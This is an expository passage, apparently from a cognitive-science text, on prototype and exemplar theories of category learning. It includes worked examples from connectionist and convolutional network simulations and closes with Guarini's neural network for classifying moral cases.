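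A rival explanation was that people might sort the prototype well only because it resembles the old distortions more than most new distortions do. Posner and Keele tried to exclude this by including new distortions that were, on average, as close to the old ones as the prototype was. People still sorted the prototype better. But Robbins and colleagues objected to how Posner and Keele had measured closeness. They had added each dot's horizontal and vertical movement, so a dot that moved three cells across and four up counted as moving seven cells, although it moved only five in a straight line. Other evidence suggested that straight-line distance was more appropriate, and by that measure the prototype was closer to the old distortions than those new distortions were.

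### Typical and untypical members

In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch argued that everyday categories have a similar structure. People judge some members to be better examples than others. For instance, they consider a cow a better example of a mammal than a whale. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the attributes of various category members. People generally considered members most typical when they shared the most attributes with the rest of their category.

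People also classify typical members of a category faster. For example, they classify a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) concludes from reaction times collected by Edward Smith, Edward Shoben and Lance Rips that people seem to use characteristic features, such as flying, even when a strict definition would leave them out.

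A category with better and worse members can still have a strict condition, such as "at least two present", and the learner may even be able to state that condition. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though they know the rule for odd numbers.

### Sorting by stored examples

Medin and Schaffer proposed that people sort new items by retrieving similar examples from memory. They denied that the judgements in these experiments depend on general knowledge about categories, but not that people have such knowledge. Theories like this are called exemplar theories, where an exemplar is a particular member of the category that the learner has encountered.

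Their rule compares a new item with each stored example, feature by feature. A match counts as 1 and a mismatch counts as some number *s* between 0 and 1. The similarity of the two items is the product of these numbers. The probability of choosing category A is the item's total similarity to the stored A examples, divided by its total similarity to all stored examples.

Suppose that cases have four features and that a learner has stored these eight:

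- Category A: 1110, 1101, 1011, 0111
- Category B: 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000

The prototypes are 1111 and 0000, and the learner has seen neither. Let *s* be 0.3 for every feature. The prototype 1111 differs from each of the four A examples in one feature, so each similarity is 0.3 and their total is 1.2. It differs from each of the four B examples in three features, so each similarity is 0.3³ = 0.027 and their total is 0.108. The learner therefore assigns 1111 to A with probability 1.2/1.308, or 92%.

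The learner has stored the example 1110. Its similarity to itself is 1, and it differs from each of the other three A examples in two features, so its total for A is 1 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.27. It differs from three of the B examples in two features and from the last in all four, so its total for B is 0.278. The learner therefore chooses A with probability 82%, which means it does better on a prototype it has never seen than on an example it has stored. With other sets of examples, it can do better on the stored ones.

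Every A example here has at least three of the four features, and every B example has at most one. The learner usually sorts them into the right categories, although nothing in its memory represents "at least three".

The same rule explains the pattern of forgetting. Medin and Schaffer treat forgetting as a loss of distinctiveness, which raises *s* and makes mismatches matter less.

| Item | Correct when *s* = 0.1 | Correct when *s* = 0.4 |
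|---|---|---|
| Stored example (1110) | 97% | 75% |
| Unseen prototype (1111) | 99% | 86% |

Forgetting affects a stored example more than the prototype because much of the example's advantage came from exactly matching its own memory, while the prototype relied on its resemblance to several examples at once. So the slower forgetting of prototypes does not show that people store them.

### Where the theories disagree

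To find a difference, Medin and Schaffer looked at how features combine. When features are either present or absent, comparing an item with two prototypes is equivalent to adding weighted evidence from each feature, as a single threshold unit does. Their own rule multiplies the similarities on each feature, so one important difference can outweigh many resemblances, as when people see that a mannequin is not a person.

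In one of their examples, category A contains 1111, 1110 and 0001, and category B contains 0000, 0011 and 1100. The new case 0101 is halfway between the prototypes 1111 and 0000. If all features have equal weight, a prototype theory predicts that people will choose at random. The exemplar rule with *s* = 0.3 predicts that they will choose A 61% of the time, mainly because 0101 differs from the stored example 0001 in only one feature.

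Medin and Schaffer ran four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, and their theory fitted the results consistently better than theories that add up the evidence from each feature. This is evidence that resemblance to particular examples affects how people sort. It counts against the simplest prototype theory, but not against every theory in which people form some abstraction.

A learner that stores examples can also learn categories that no single threshold unit can sort. If it has stored all eight three-feature cases for "an odd number present", the exemplar rule makes the right answer more likely than the wrong one for every case whenever *s* is below 1. But if it has never seen 111, the wrong answer becomes more likely for that case, because the most similar cases are 110, 101 and 011, which all have an even number of features present. With *s* = 0.1, the learner gets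 111 right only 9% of the time. An exemplar learner's inductive bias is to put similar cases in the same category, so it generalises well only when similar cases do tend to belong together.

### A prototype that appears only at retrieval

*"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (Hintzman, 1986) extended the exemplar approach with a computer simulation called MINERVA 2. The model stores a separate trace of every experience, even when an item repeats. Each trace is a list of features with values of +1, −1 or 0, where 0 means the feature is missing or unknown.

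The model compares a cue with all traces at once. The similarity of a trace to the cue is the number of matching features minus the number of opposite ones, divided by the number of features known in either. The model cubes this similarity to get the trace's activation, so that close matches dominate. Traces with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 get activations of 0.512 and 0.008, a ratio of 64 to 1. The model then multiplies each trace's features by its activation and adds up the results to produce what Hintzman calls the echo. Features that the active traces share reinforce each other in the echo, while features peculiar to single traces tend to cancel out.

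Hintzman gave the model three categories with three, six and nine examples. Each trace had ten features for the category's name and thirteen for the item. He made each example by reversing four of the prototype's thirteen features. He then used only the category's name as a cue and compared the echo with the prototype, which the model had never received. Over 20 runs, the average correlation was 0.62 for the categories with three examples, 0.73 for those with six and 0.79 for those with nine. In one run with nine examples, the echo had the wrong sign on one feature, compared with four in each stored example.

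MINERVA 2 can therefore produce something close to a prototype without storing one. The echo is an internal state that the model can feed back into memory as a new cue. If a readable internal state counts as a representation, the model does represent the centre of the category, but only during retrieval. This is one way that Posner and Keele's second possibility, abstraction at the time of the test, could work.

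The model also reproduced the main experimental findings. It sorted prototypes better than mild distortions, and mild distortions better than severe ones. When Hintzman erased three-quarters of the stored features, its performance fell less on the prototypes than on the old examples. It reproduced the common mistake of putting random patterns into the larger categories more often, assigning 22% of them to the categories with three examples, 31% to those with six and 34% to those with nine. Prototype theories have trouble explaining this mistake, because a larger category should give people a more accurate prototype and make it easier to reject patterns that don't belong.

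MINERVA 2 matched other results less well. It forgot faster than people do, though the match improved when Hintzman stored six copies of each example. Posner and Keele had found that people sorted severe distortions better after training on more varied examples, whereas MINERVA 2 did better after training on less varied ones. Hintzman replied that people with varied examples needed many more trials to reach the required accuracy, so they may have done better because they practised more. That is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't settle how variety affects learning.

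### Changing the labels

Robbins and colleagues looked for behaviour that would distinguish knowledge of examples from knowledge of the category. In their first experiment, students learned to sort eight dot patterns, four from each of two prototypes. The experimenters then immediately swapped the correct labels for half of the patterns in each category.

Someone who had memorised each pattern with its label should make errors mainly on the changed patterns, while someone who knew only the two categories could not tell which patterns had changed and should make errors equally on both kinds. Changed patterns accounted for 67% of the errors after the first round among students who kept the same patterns, and 71% among students who had learned unrelated patterns, which have no prototype to abstract. The students therefore seem to have relied on their memory of particular patterns.

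When the experimenters waited 24 or 72 hours before swapping the labels, the students made errors equally often on changed and unchanged patterns. Because the students could still sort the patterns correctly before the swap, Robbins and colleagues inferred that the students now relied on some form of abstract knowledge. Exemplar theory can also explain this result, because if the memories of four similar patterns have blurred together, a person may still know which category they came from but be unable to keep track of which two have changed. Four examples blurred in this way are hard to distinguish from one prototype.

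### Evidence from amnesia

In 1993 Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire reported that patients with amnesia, who have great difficulty forming new conscious memories, sorted dot patterns about as well as healthy people did, but were much worse at recognising patterns they had seen before. If people sort by remembering examples, the patients should have been bad at sorting too. Knowlton and Squire concluded that the brain has separate systems for remembering items and for learning categories.

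The year before, they and Seth Ramus had reported a similar result for artificial grammars. In such experiments, people study strings of letters that follow hidden rules about which letters can come next. The experimenter then tells them that there were rules and asks them to judge whether new strings follow them. People usually do better than chance but can say little about the rules. The amnesic patients judged new strings about as well as healthy people but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied.

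These findings are good evidence that people can learn a category without being able to recall the examples or state a rule, but they do not establish that the patients had learned the grammar's rules. Strings that follow the same rules tend to share pairs and triples of letters, so someone could classify strings fairly well by noticing which fragments seem familiar.

The findings do not require two memory systems either. An exemplar theorist can suppose that patients have a single store of examples that are less distinct than those of healthy people. In the four-feature example, an item's familiarity can be defined as its total similarity to everything in memory. When *s* is 0.1, the stored case 1110 has a familiarity of 1.06 and the unseen prototype 1111 has 0.40, so it is easy to tell which one is old. When *s* is 0.4, the figures are 1.99 and 1.86, which are almost the same, but the learner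 still puts the prototype in the right category 86% of the time. Less distinct memories therefore harm recognition much more than sorting. Sorting still gets somewhat worse, so this explanation works only if the decline is small enough to go unnoticed in a small group of patients.

People can also learn the category during the test. In Knowlton and Squire's task, people first look at 40 severe distortions of one prototype without knowing that they form a category. The test then includes the prototype four times, 20 mild distortions of it, 20 new severe distortions and 40 random patterns. Someone who notices that many of the test patterns look alike can begin to sort them. Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery showed that people perform well on this test even without training. A patient who performs normally may therefore not have learned anything in training.

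The make-up of the test can also create what looks like a prototype effect. In a later version, 149 students at Indiana University had the usual training, but the test repeated one randomly chosen severe distortion four times and included 20 near-copies of it. The students accepted this arbitrary pattern as a member 71% of the time and the real prototype only 58% of the time. In the standard test, other students accepted the prototype 75% of the time. People's preference for the prototype therefore depends heavily on what they see during the test, which undermines some psychologists' argument that the strength of this preference refutes exemplar theories. The result does not show that people store every example, since the students could also have formed a new prototype during the test.

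### One learning system or several

There is also evidence for multiple systems beyond the dot-pattern experiments. Some psychologists distinguish categories with a rule that people can easily put into words, such as "the lines are short", from categories that require combining features such as length and angle in a way that is hard to describe. They argue that people learn the first kind by testing rules and the second by a slower process that depends on immediate feedback. In support, they found that delaying feedback by a few seconds impairs learning of the second kind but has little effect on the first.

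In 2012 John Dunn, Ben Newell and Michael Kalish reproduced this difference, but only when a picture resembling the items filled the delay. The difference disappeared when they used a fixed, less similar picture. The delay itself therefore did not cause the difference, but interference from the picture may have. Even if there are two systems, the one that handles hard-to-describe categories could store examples, a prototype or something else.

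Behaviour rules out some possibilities. A learner that recognised only exact matches could not sort new dot patterns, as people do, and a prototype learner that gave all features equal weight would show no preference about 0101. But prototype and exemplar theories are both flexible. A prototype theory can allow several prototypes per category, and with one prototype per example it is the same as an exemplar theory. A network that combines all its examples in one set of weights can also show a prototype effect. The answers of Hintzman's model were compatible with either stored examples or a prototype, but he could inspect its memory and confirm that it contained 18 traces and no prototype.

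## Simulations of category learning in small networks

Hintzman's model stores a separate trace of every example and combines the traces only when a cue arrives. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, described a network that instead combines examples as it stores them, so that none keeps a separate trace. People sometimes do best on a prototype they have never seen, as in Posner and Keele's experiments, and sometimes on the examples they have studied. McClelland and Rumelhart wanted one mechanism that would produce both results.

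### Adding traces together in one set of weights

Each unit in the model is connected to every other unit but not to itself. A unit's activation ranges from −1 to +1 and gradually returns to 0 when the unit receives no input. An item, such as the sight of a dog, is a list of +1s and −1s, one for each unit.

That entry is the unit's external input, because it comes from outside the group. The unit's internal input is the weighted sum of the other units' activations. The unit adds the two inputs. A positive total pushes its activation towards +1, and a negative total pushes it towards −1. Since each unit's activation affects all the others, the group takes time to settle, and McClelland and Rumelhart let it run for 50 cycles per item.

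Only then do the weights change. The aim is for each unit's internal input to match its external input, because the other units can then fill in any part of the item that is missing later. A formula known as the delta rule gives the change in the weight from unit j to unit i:

change in weight = S × (external input to i − internal input to i) × activation of j

S is a constant that controls the speed of learning. Suppose unit i has an external input of +1 but an internal input of only +0.4 from the other units. The difference is +0.6, so the weights from units with positive activation go up and the weights from units with negative activation go down. Both changes raise the internal input the next time the item appears. When the two inputs match, the difference is 0 and learning stops. The threshold unit for "at least two present" also learned by correcting its errors, but somebody had to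 supply the right answers, whereas this network uses the item itself as the right answer.

An item's trace is the set of changes it makes to the weights, and the traces of all items add up in the same weights. In one demonstration, a network of eight units learned two very different items, each presented ten times. Learning the first item raised the units' response to it from 0.5 to 0.7, and learning the second did not change that response.

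### Dogs, cats and bagels

To simulate category learning, McClelland and Rumelhart imagined a boy who sees many dogs, each only once and each with a different name. They used 24 units, 16 for a dog's appearance and 8 for its name. The prototype was a random list of 16 signs. For each of 50 dogs, they chose a random name and gave every sign in the prototype a 20% chance of flipping, so a typical dog differed from the prototype in about three features.

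After the 50 dogs, the network could fill in the whole prototype from a part of it, and it responded more strongly to the prototype than to any distortion of it. It had learned no name for the prototype, since the names had nothing to do with the dogs' appearance. (The network had probably met the prototype itself once or twice, because a dog with 16 features has about a 3% chance of escaping every flip. One or two traces out of 50 could hardly account for the result.)

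The same weights can hold several prototypes. In the next simulation, the network received 50 distorted examples each of a dog, a cat and a bagel, along with their names. The dog and cat prototypes agreed on 12 of their 16 features. After training, each name produced the right appearance and each appearance the right name, with every sign correct. When McClelland and Rumelhart left out the names, the network still learned the three kinds of thing and could complete any of them from a part that the others did not share.

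A network can also retain particular examples. In a third simulation, the boy knows two dogs, Rover and Fido, and keeps meeting new dogs in the park that his father just calls "dog". After training, the name "dog" retrieved the prototype, while "Rover" and "Fido" retrieved those two animals, even though Rover differed from the prototype in only one feature.

McClelland and Rumelhart concluded that the model "behaves as though it had learned prototypes or rules", to the extent that prototypes or rules describe the structure of what it has encountered. Whether it has learned them in any stronger sense depends on its weights, which are easier to examine in a smaller network.

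### Six exemplars in six units

Suppose a network has six units and learns from six exemplars. The prototype is + + + + + +, and each exemplar is the prototype with one sign flipped, so the first is − + + + + + and the last is + + + + + −. The network never receives the prototype. To keep the arithmetic short, it can use a simpler rule than the delta rule. For each exemplar, it multiplies the signs of two units and adds the product to the weight between them.

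For the first and second units, the first two exemplars each give a product of −1, because the units have opposite signs. The other four exemplars each give +1, because both signs are +. The weight is therefore 4 − 2 = 2, and the same reasoning gives a weight of 2 for every pair of units.

An item's fit to these weights can be measured by multiplying each unit's activation by its internal input and adding the results. For the prototype, each unit receives 2 from each of the other five, or 10 in all, so the total is 6 × 10 = 60. For a stored exemplar, the flipped unit also receives 10, but its activation is −1, so it contributes −10. Each of the other five units receives 2 from four units and −2 from the flipped one, or 6 in all, so together they contribute 30. The exemplar's total is therefore 20. The prototype, which the network has never received, fits the weights three times as well as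 the exemplars that produced them.

Nothing in these weights is specific to the six exemplars. Storing the prototype twice would also have made every weight 2, so no one could tell from the weights alone which had been stored. Hintzman could count the traces in his model's memory, but this network doesn't keep separate traces.

No unit or weight represents the prototype either, but the network can produce it as an internal state during retrieval, much like the echo in Hintzman's model. When the first exemplar appears, the internal input is +10 for the first unit and +6 for the others. All six inputs are positive, so they push the first unit towards + and the activity as a whole towards the prototype.

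Membership also requires a limit on how far an item may be from the centre. Suppose another unit received the score and turned on whenever the score exceeded 10. It would accept the prototype and all six exemplars, and reject any item with two flipped signs, which scores −4. But it would also accept − − − − − −, which scores 60, because multiplying signs records only whether two units agree. The network would be following "at least five signs the same", a proxy pattern for "at least five pluses" that fits every example it has stored. McClelland and Rumelhart did not include such a unit in their simulations. They calculated the strength of the network's response themselves, and left for later work how a network would turn it into an answer.

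The prototype's advantage in this example depends on how many of the six exemplars the network has stored:

| Exemplars stored | Score of the unseen prototype | Score of a stored exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
| 3 | 30 | 26 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 |

Each new exemplar adds 10 to the prototype's score and subtracts 2 from the score of every exemplar already stored. The network responds best to the stored exemplars when there are one or two of them, and to the prototype when there are three or more.

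### Few examples and many

People show a similar shift. Knapp and Anderson (1983), in *A Theory of Categorization Based on Distributed Memory Storage*, predicted it from a model that also learns by adding up products. Each exemplar in the model is a list of activations p + d, where p is the category average and d is the exemplar's deviation from it. Whenever an exemplar occurs with the category's name, the network adds the product of the two to its weights. After n exemplars, the weights contain n copies of p and the sum of n deviations. The deviations point in random directions, so in a large category they mostly cancel and the network responds most strongly to p. In a small category they don't cancel, and the network responds more strongly to the exemplars it has stored.

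In the experiment, people learned three categories of dot patterns. One category had a single exemplar, shown 24 times. Another had six exemplars, shown four times each, and the third had 24, shown once each. The analysis covered 15 people, all of whom sorted the single exemplar correctly every time in the test. In the larger categories, people were less accurate on the old exemplars and more accurate on new ones and on the prototype. In the category of 24, they were more accurate on the prototype than on the old exemplars.

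To simulate this, Knapp and Anderson represented each dot as a bump of activity that fades with distance on a map of the visual field. When dots from different exemplars fall close together, their bumps merge, and the highest point can be somewhere no exemplar had a dot. Suppose that four exemplars place a dot at equal distances around its position in the prototype. The middle is then the highest point if each dot is less than about 0.69 length constants away, where a length constant is the distance over which a bump fades to 37% of its height. If the dots are farther out, the four separate bumps are higher than the middle.

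The length constant is the model's only adjustable number. Knapp and Anderson estimated it from a different experiment, in which ten people rated how similar pairs of dot patterns looked, and used the same value for category learning. Without being tuned to do so, the simulation reproduced the shift from old exemplars to the prototype, though only in general shape, because converting the network's responses into percentages would have required further assumptions. The model also explains why Donald Homa and colleagues found no advantage for the prototype over old exemplars in 1973. Knapp and Anderson estimated that the dots in that experiment had moved about four length constants, too far for the bumps to merge.

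The same shift occurs in the 1985 model. Bruce Whittlesea had shown people strings of letters and then tested how well they could identify briefly flashed strings. McClelland and Rumelhart simulated his seven experiments and added one of their own. Wherever Whittlesea had found a difference between two kinds of string within an experiment, the simulation produced a difference in the same direction. After training on five strings that each differed from the prototype in two letters, the network's response improved by 0.29 for the trained strings and by 0.24 for the prototype. When the five strings each differed from the prototype in only one letter, the response improved more for the prototype (0.28) than for the trained strings (0.24).

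A simulation of this kind shows that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a behaviour. A single set of summed traces can produce a preference for the prototype in one case and for old examples in another, so a learner who shows both preferences need not have two memories.

A good match with behaviour is weak evidence that people have such a memory. Knapp and Anderson admit that a pure prototype model and Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model can also predict most or all of their findings. McClelland and Rumelhart say much the same of models that store separate traces. They prefer their own model partly because it learns by correcting errors, which fits the finding that people learn more when they spread out their practice. If people forget part of an item between sessions, they have a larger error to correct when they see it again. This argument supports error correction, but an exemplar theorist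 could perhaps add that to a store of separate traces.

The choice of encoding raises further doubt. The delta rule can learn a set of items perfectly only if a weighted sum of the other units' activations predicts each unit's external input. Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel found in 1981 that people can learn categories that no weighted sum of separate features can distinguish. In one experiment, participants learned such a category more easily than one that a weighted sum could distinguish. McClelland and Rumelhart reply that their network could learn these categories too, if each feature's encoding depends on the other features present, but they concede that the choice of such an encoding is "rather ad hoc". This matters here because a modeller who supplies a unit for "features one and two together" has already represented part of the pattern, so the network did not have to find it.

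### Word classes from word order

In the simulations so far, an item's own features determined its category. Whether a word is a noun depends instead on how it combines with other words, and a child who hears sentences doesn't get a list of the nouns. Elman (1990) gave a network a simple version of this problem, which McClelland compared to learning a language by listening to the radio.

Elman generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from a vocabulary of 29 nouns and verbs. He joined them into a stream of 27,354 words with no breaks between sentences. Each word had its own input unit, so the inputs for "cat" and "dog" were no more alike than those for "cat" and "smash". The network received one word at a time and had to predict the next.

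The network had a middle layer of 150 units, called hidden units, between its inputs and outputs. Another 150 units, the context units, held a copy of the hidden units' activations from the previous step. At each step, the hidden units received the new word together with this copy, so their activity could reflect earlier words in the sentence. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, explains that nobody specifies the hidden units' activations, so training can turn them into a memory for whatever the task requires.

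Nobody could predict every next word in such a stream, because many words can follow "woman". The best a network can do is make each output proportional to the probability of the word it stands for. After six passes through the stream, Elman's network came close, averaging 0.916 on a measure where 1 means exactly the right proportions.

Elman then recorded the hidden activations for every word in the stream, averaged them for each of the 29 words, and grouped the averages by similarity. The verbs formed one large cluster and the nouns another. The verbs divided into those that always take an object, those that sometimes do and those that never do. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and then into smaller groups such as humans, animals, foods and breakable things. (The semantic network of Rumelhart, Rogers and McClelland, which learns facts about plants and animals, also forms clusters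 of this sort.) Elman also replaced "man" throughout with "zog", a word the network had never received. Without further training, the average for "zog" fell where the average for "man" had been.

Tony Plate pointed out that the averages could be alike even in a network that had learned nothing, because the hidden activations depend partly on the preceding words, and nouns of the same kind tend to follow the same words. The result with "zog" has the same weakness, since "zog" came after exactly the words that "man" had come after. Elman responded to Plate by grouping the individual occurrences without averaging them. The tree had the same shape, and no occurrence of a word ended up in another word's branch. This rules out averaging as the cause, but the activations for each occurrence still depend partly on the preceding words. Running the same sentences through the untrained network would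 have been a more direct check. The good predictions do not show that the network learned the categories either, because with only 29 words a network could learn separately what tends to follow each one.

Training still probably organised the hidden activity, since other networks of this design developed similar structure on a task that left less room for doubt. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained such networks on strings from an artificial grammar, like those Knowlton and Squire gave to amnesic patients. A network could learn to identify the grammatical strings perfectly. Its hidden activations formed clusters that carried information about the whole path taken through the grammar, to the extent that the path mattered for predicting what came next.

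If "noun" has a representation in Elman's network, it is distributed: a region of possible hidden activity rather than a single unit. The output units receive only the hidden activations, so whatever the network uses to predict that a verb will follow must be in those activations. But the output units may not use the difference between the noun and verb regions. They might respond only to details that identify each word. Clustering alone cannot show which is true. A test would have to move the activity from one region to the other and check whether the predictions change accordingly.

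### Learning that makes members alike

Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, studied categorical perception in networks trained with supervision. Categorical perception is the tendency to see differences within a category as smaller than equal differences across its boundary. For example, two shades of yellow look more alike than a yellow and a green that are just as far apart in wavelength.

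The items were eight lines, with lengths from 1 to 8. Harnad and colleagues first trained a network to reproduce its input, and measured the distance between the hidden activations for each pair of lines. They then trained it to name the lines as well, with one name for lines 1 to 4 and another for lines 5 to 8, and measured the distances again. In almost every case, the activations had moved closer together for lines with the same name and further apart for lines with different names.

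Harnad and colleagues considered several possible causes of the effect. The network still compressed the categories with 12 hidden units for eight lines, so the effect did not depend on having too few hidden units. It was already present, though smaller, as soon as the network could sort the lines, so training for longer than necessary could not be the only cause. Another possible cause was using the same network, with the weights it had already learned, for both tasks. When they instead compared networks that had only reproduced the lines with separate networks that had also named them, the effect was much weaker and appeared with only some encodings of the lines.

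They explain this geometrically. Learning to reproduce the lines spreads the eight points out in the space of hidden activations, often into its corners. To name the lines, the network must separate the two groups with a single flat boundary. Training pushes the points away from this boundary, and it pushes the closest points most strongly. Because the space is limited, points on the same side end up closer together.

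In the simplest encoding, each line turns on its own input unit. Line 3 is then no more similar to line 4 than to line 8, and the short lines have in common only that each turns on unit 1, 2, 3 or 4. More networks failed to learn the categories with encodings of this kind than with encodings in which similar lengths share input units. But many succeeded, and in those networks the short lines came to produce similar hidden activity even though their inputs were not similar. Similarity inside a learner can therefore result from learning the category and is not necessarily what made the category learnable.

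The change also makes the category easier to read, in Kirsh's sense that it takes less work to extract. Once a flat boundary separates the two groups, a single threshold unit can use the hidden activations to distinguish them. In this respect, training moved the network towards an explicit representation of which side of the category boundary an input falls on, but not of a rule such as "length 4 or less".

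Harnad and colleagues also left some lines, such as 3 and 6, out of the naming task. The compression extended to these lines only when the encoding let each line partly activate its neighbours' input units. A network can thus learn a bare list of alternatives by training on all of them, but it needs some similarity in the input to treat a new item the same way.

### Posner and Keele's experiment on image networks

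A prototype effect can arise in small networks without a stored prototype, but the modeller chooses their size, encoding and training. A stricter test is to run an experiment designed for people on networks built for other purposes. Van Maldegem, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) did this in *Replicating Posner & Keele (1968) with Standard Convolutional Neural Networks*, using AlexNet, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which were designed between 2012 and 2017. These convolutional networks process images by applying the same small filters at every position. They had already learned to classify photographs, which served as a rough equivalent of the visual experience people bring to the laboratory.

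The materials followed Posner and Keele's third experiment. They comprised six categories of nine-dot patterns, and each network learned three categories at a time from four distorted exemplars per category. Training continued until the network classified every pattern correctly in two successive passes. In the test, the network classified the old exemplars, the unseen prototypes, new exemplars with the same amount of distortion, and new exemplars with less distortion. Van Maldegem and colleagues repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing three categories from six.

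People in the original experiment classified the prototypes about as accurately as the exemplars they had studied. In every network, however, accuracy on the two differed significantly, almost certainly in favour of the old exemplars, which the network had just learned to classify perfectly. AlexNet and DenseNet-121 classified the prototypes better than new exemplars, which may indicate a weak bias towards the prototype. ResNet-18 did no better on the prototypes than on the mildly distorted new exemplars. Van Maldegem and colleagues call the findings preliminary and suggest that a mixture of prototype and exemplar theories may describe the networks best.

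AlexNet came closest to people. It also made nearly as many errors in training, an average of 34.72 compared with 37.5 for people, while DenseNet-121 made 9.59 and ResNet-18 made 6.52. With only three networks, this may be a coincidence, but the faster learners may have fitted the individual patterns without relying much on what the patterns had in common.

The result is consistent with the smaller simulations. Knapp and Anderson's model also favours old exemplars when there are few of them, and these networks learned from only four per category. But people who learned from the same number did not favour the old exemplars. Van Maldegem and colleagues kept the number at four, as in the original experiment, so it is not known whether these networks would move towards the prototype with 24 exemplars, as people did in Knapp and Anderson's experiment.

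## Networks trained to sort actions into permissible and impermissible

Jonathan Dancy suggested in 1999 that a network might learn the difference between right and wrong, which would answer the objection that nobody could learn it without principles. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, splits this suggestion into two claims. The first is that a network might classify new moral cases based on cases it had already learned, and the second is that it might do so without general rules, principles or standards of any kind. Every network follows some rules, such as the formula for changing its weights, but those rules have no moral content.

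Paul Churchland regards moral knowledge as a set of skills that reside in the connections between neurons. In his account, as a person learns, the space of possible activity in some layer of the brain divides first into regions for morally significant and insignificant actions, then for bad and praiseworthy ones, then for lying, cheating, betraying and so on. Each region has a central point, the prototype, and a person sees an action as a betrayal when it produces activity close enough to the prototype for betrayal. An action is morally ambiguous if it activates two prototypes that call for incompatible responses. In a moral argument, each side stresses different similarities to shift the other's activity towards another prototype. Churchland's diagram of this moral space was conjectural, and he modelled it on a network that recognised faces.

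### The Moral Case Classifier

Marcello Guarini trained a network on moral cases to test Dancy's view. His Moral Case Classifier has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and 1 output unit. It uses Elman's design, so it can receive a case one phrase at a time and keep track of the earlier phrases.

In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. The description may add one or more of six motives and one or more of eight consequences. The correct output is 1 for a permissible action and −1 for an impermissible one, as in these examples:

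| Case | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | −1 |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | −1 |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved | 1 |

The network cannot succeed by attending only to whether someone kills, because killing is sometimes permissible and allowing someone to die is sometimes not.

Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing, a small sample of the cases the phrases could form. If any set of motives could be combined with any set of consequences, there would be 2 × 2 × 2⁶ × 2⁸ = 65,536 cases.

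Guarini tried two training methods. In one, the target output stayed at 0 until the network had received the whole case. In the other, the network also had to classify the incomplete case as each part arrived. He found the second method far better. Some networks learned the cases only this way, and those that could learn by either method always learned faster with it. This fits Churchland's observation that networks often need to learn simple skills before complicated ones.

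Training on partial cases also gives the network more information. If adding a motive changes the correct answer, the network gets an error signal tied to that motive. The method therefore encourages the network to treat each phrase as having its own effect, which matters for Guarini's later conclusion.

The test results Guarini reports in detail concern a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Thomson. In it, you wake up connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may also end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people reply that disconnecting yourself only allows the violinist to die, whereas abortion is killing. Guarini labelled the cases as these people would, marking it permissible to allow someone to die to escape an imposed burden but impermissible to kill someone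 to escape one.

The training set contained four cases of each sort, and the test set contained 33 of each. The network gave the expected answer for all 66 test cases, so it generalised to new combinations of phrases. But whenever this burden was present, the action alone determined the expected answer, so a learner could get all 66 right by detecting the burden and checking whether Jack or Jill killed or allowed a death. Guarini does not give an overall score for the 267 test cases, so it is hard to say how well the network handled more complicated mixtures.

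### Total, contributory and surveyable standards

Whether the network learned "without standards" depends on what a standard is. A total standard settles the verdict whatever else is true. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, then Jill acted wrongly in killing Jack, even though she was defending herself. A contributory standard settles only whether a feature counts for or against an action. On this reading, killing counts against Jill's action and self-defence counts in its favour, so the action may be permissible on balance.

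In the strong version of a contributory standard, a feature always counts by the same amount. Guarini adopts a weaker version, in which a feature always counts in the same direction but the amount can vary. For example, planning a killing in advance may make it worse in a bank robbery, but less bad in a war of self-defence if the planning keeps soldiers within the laws of war. Some conditions can also stop a feature from counting at all. Breaking a promise may not count against someone if circumstances made the promise impossible to keep.

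These definitions also apply to the categories with three features. The threshold unit with weights 1, 1, 1 follows strong contributory standards for "at least two present", because each feature always adds 1 to the total. "An odd number present" has no contributory standards, even in the weak sense, because each feature can count either way. It does have total standards, but each must specify all three features. The claim that a network follows contributory standards is therefore substantive, since a network could sort its cases correctly and still be more like the odd-number network.

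Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, also asks whether a standard is surveyable, meaning short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. A principle that filled a thousand encyclopedia volumes would not be surveyable, and he thinks even one volume is probably too much. A weak contributory standard can be surveyable even if nobody could list everything that affects how much a feature counts, because people only need a manageable list of the conditions that switch it on or off.

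Surveyability depends on human limits, which need not apply to a machine. Guarini estimates that a thousand volumes would hold about 200 million lines of code, roughly the size of the Debian 4.0 operating system. He also points out that people might explicitly represent and process a very long principle without being aware of it. Even if we cannot state the pattern for "wrong action", an internal state might still represent it.

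### The case for contributory standards

Guarini first tested features separately. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, although no training case consisted of that phrase alone. He then replaced the action with a vector (the list of numbers that encodes a phrase) that the network had never received, so the input was in effect "Jill ___ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results". The network classified this as permissible. Since it classified killing to escape a burden as impermissible, Guarini inferred that killing counts toward impermissible, that freedom from a burden counts toward permissible, and that killing has more weight.

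Dancy objects in general to this kind of test. How a feature counts may depend on other features, so its effect in isolation may differ from its effect alongside them. The odd-number category shows that he is right about the logic, since 100 on its own would suggest that the first feature always counts towards membership. Guarini's answer is to remove only the other contributing features and keep the conditions that allow the feature to count. This works only if the contributing features do not determine whether one another count, and a particularist may say that they do. The unfamiliar vector is also not a true blank, because it still sends input to the hidden units.

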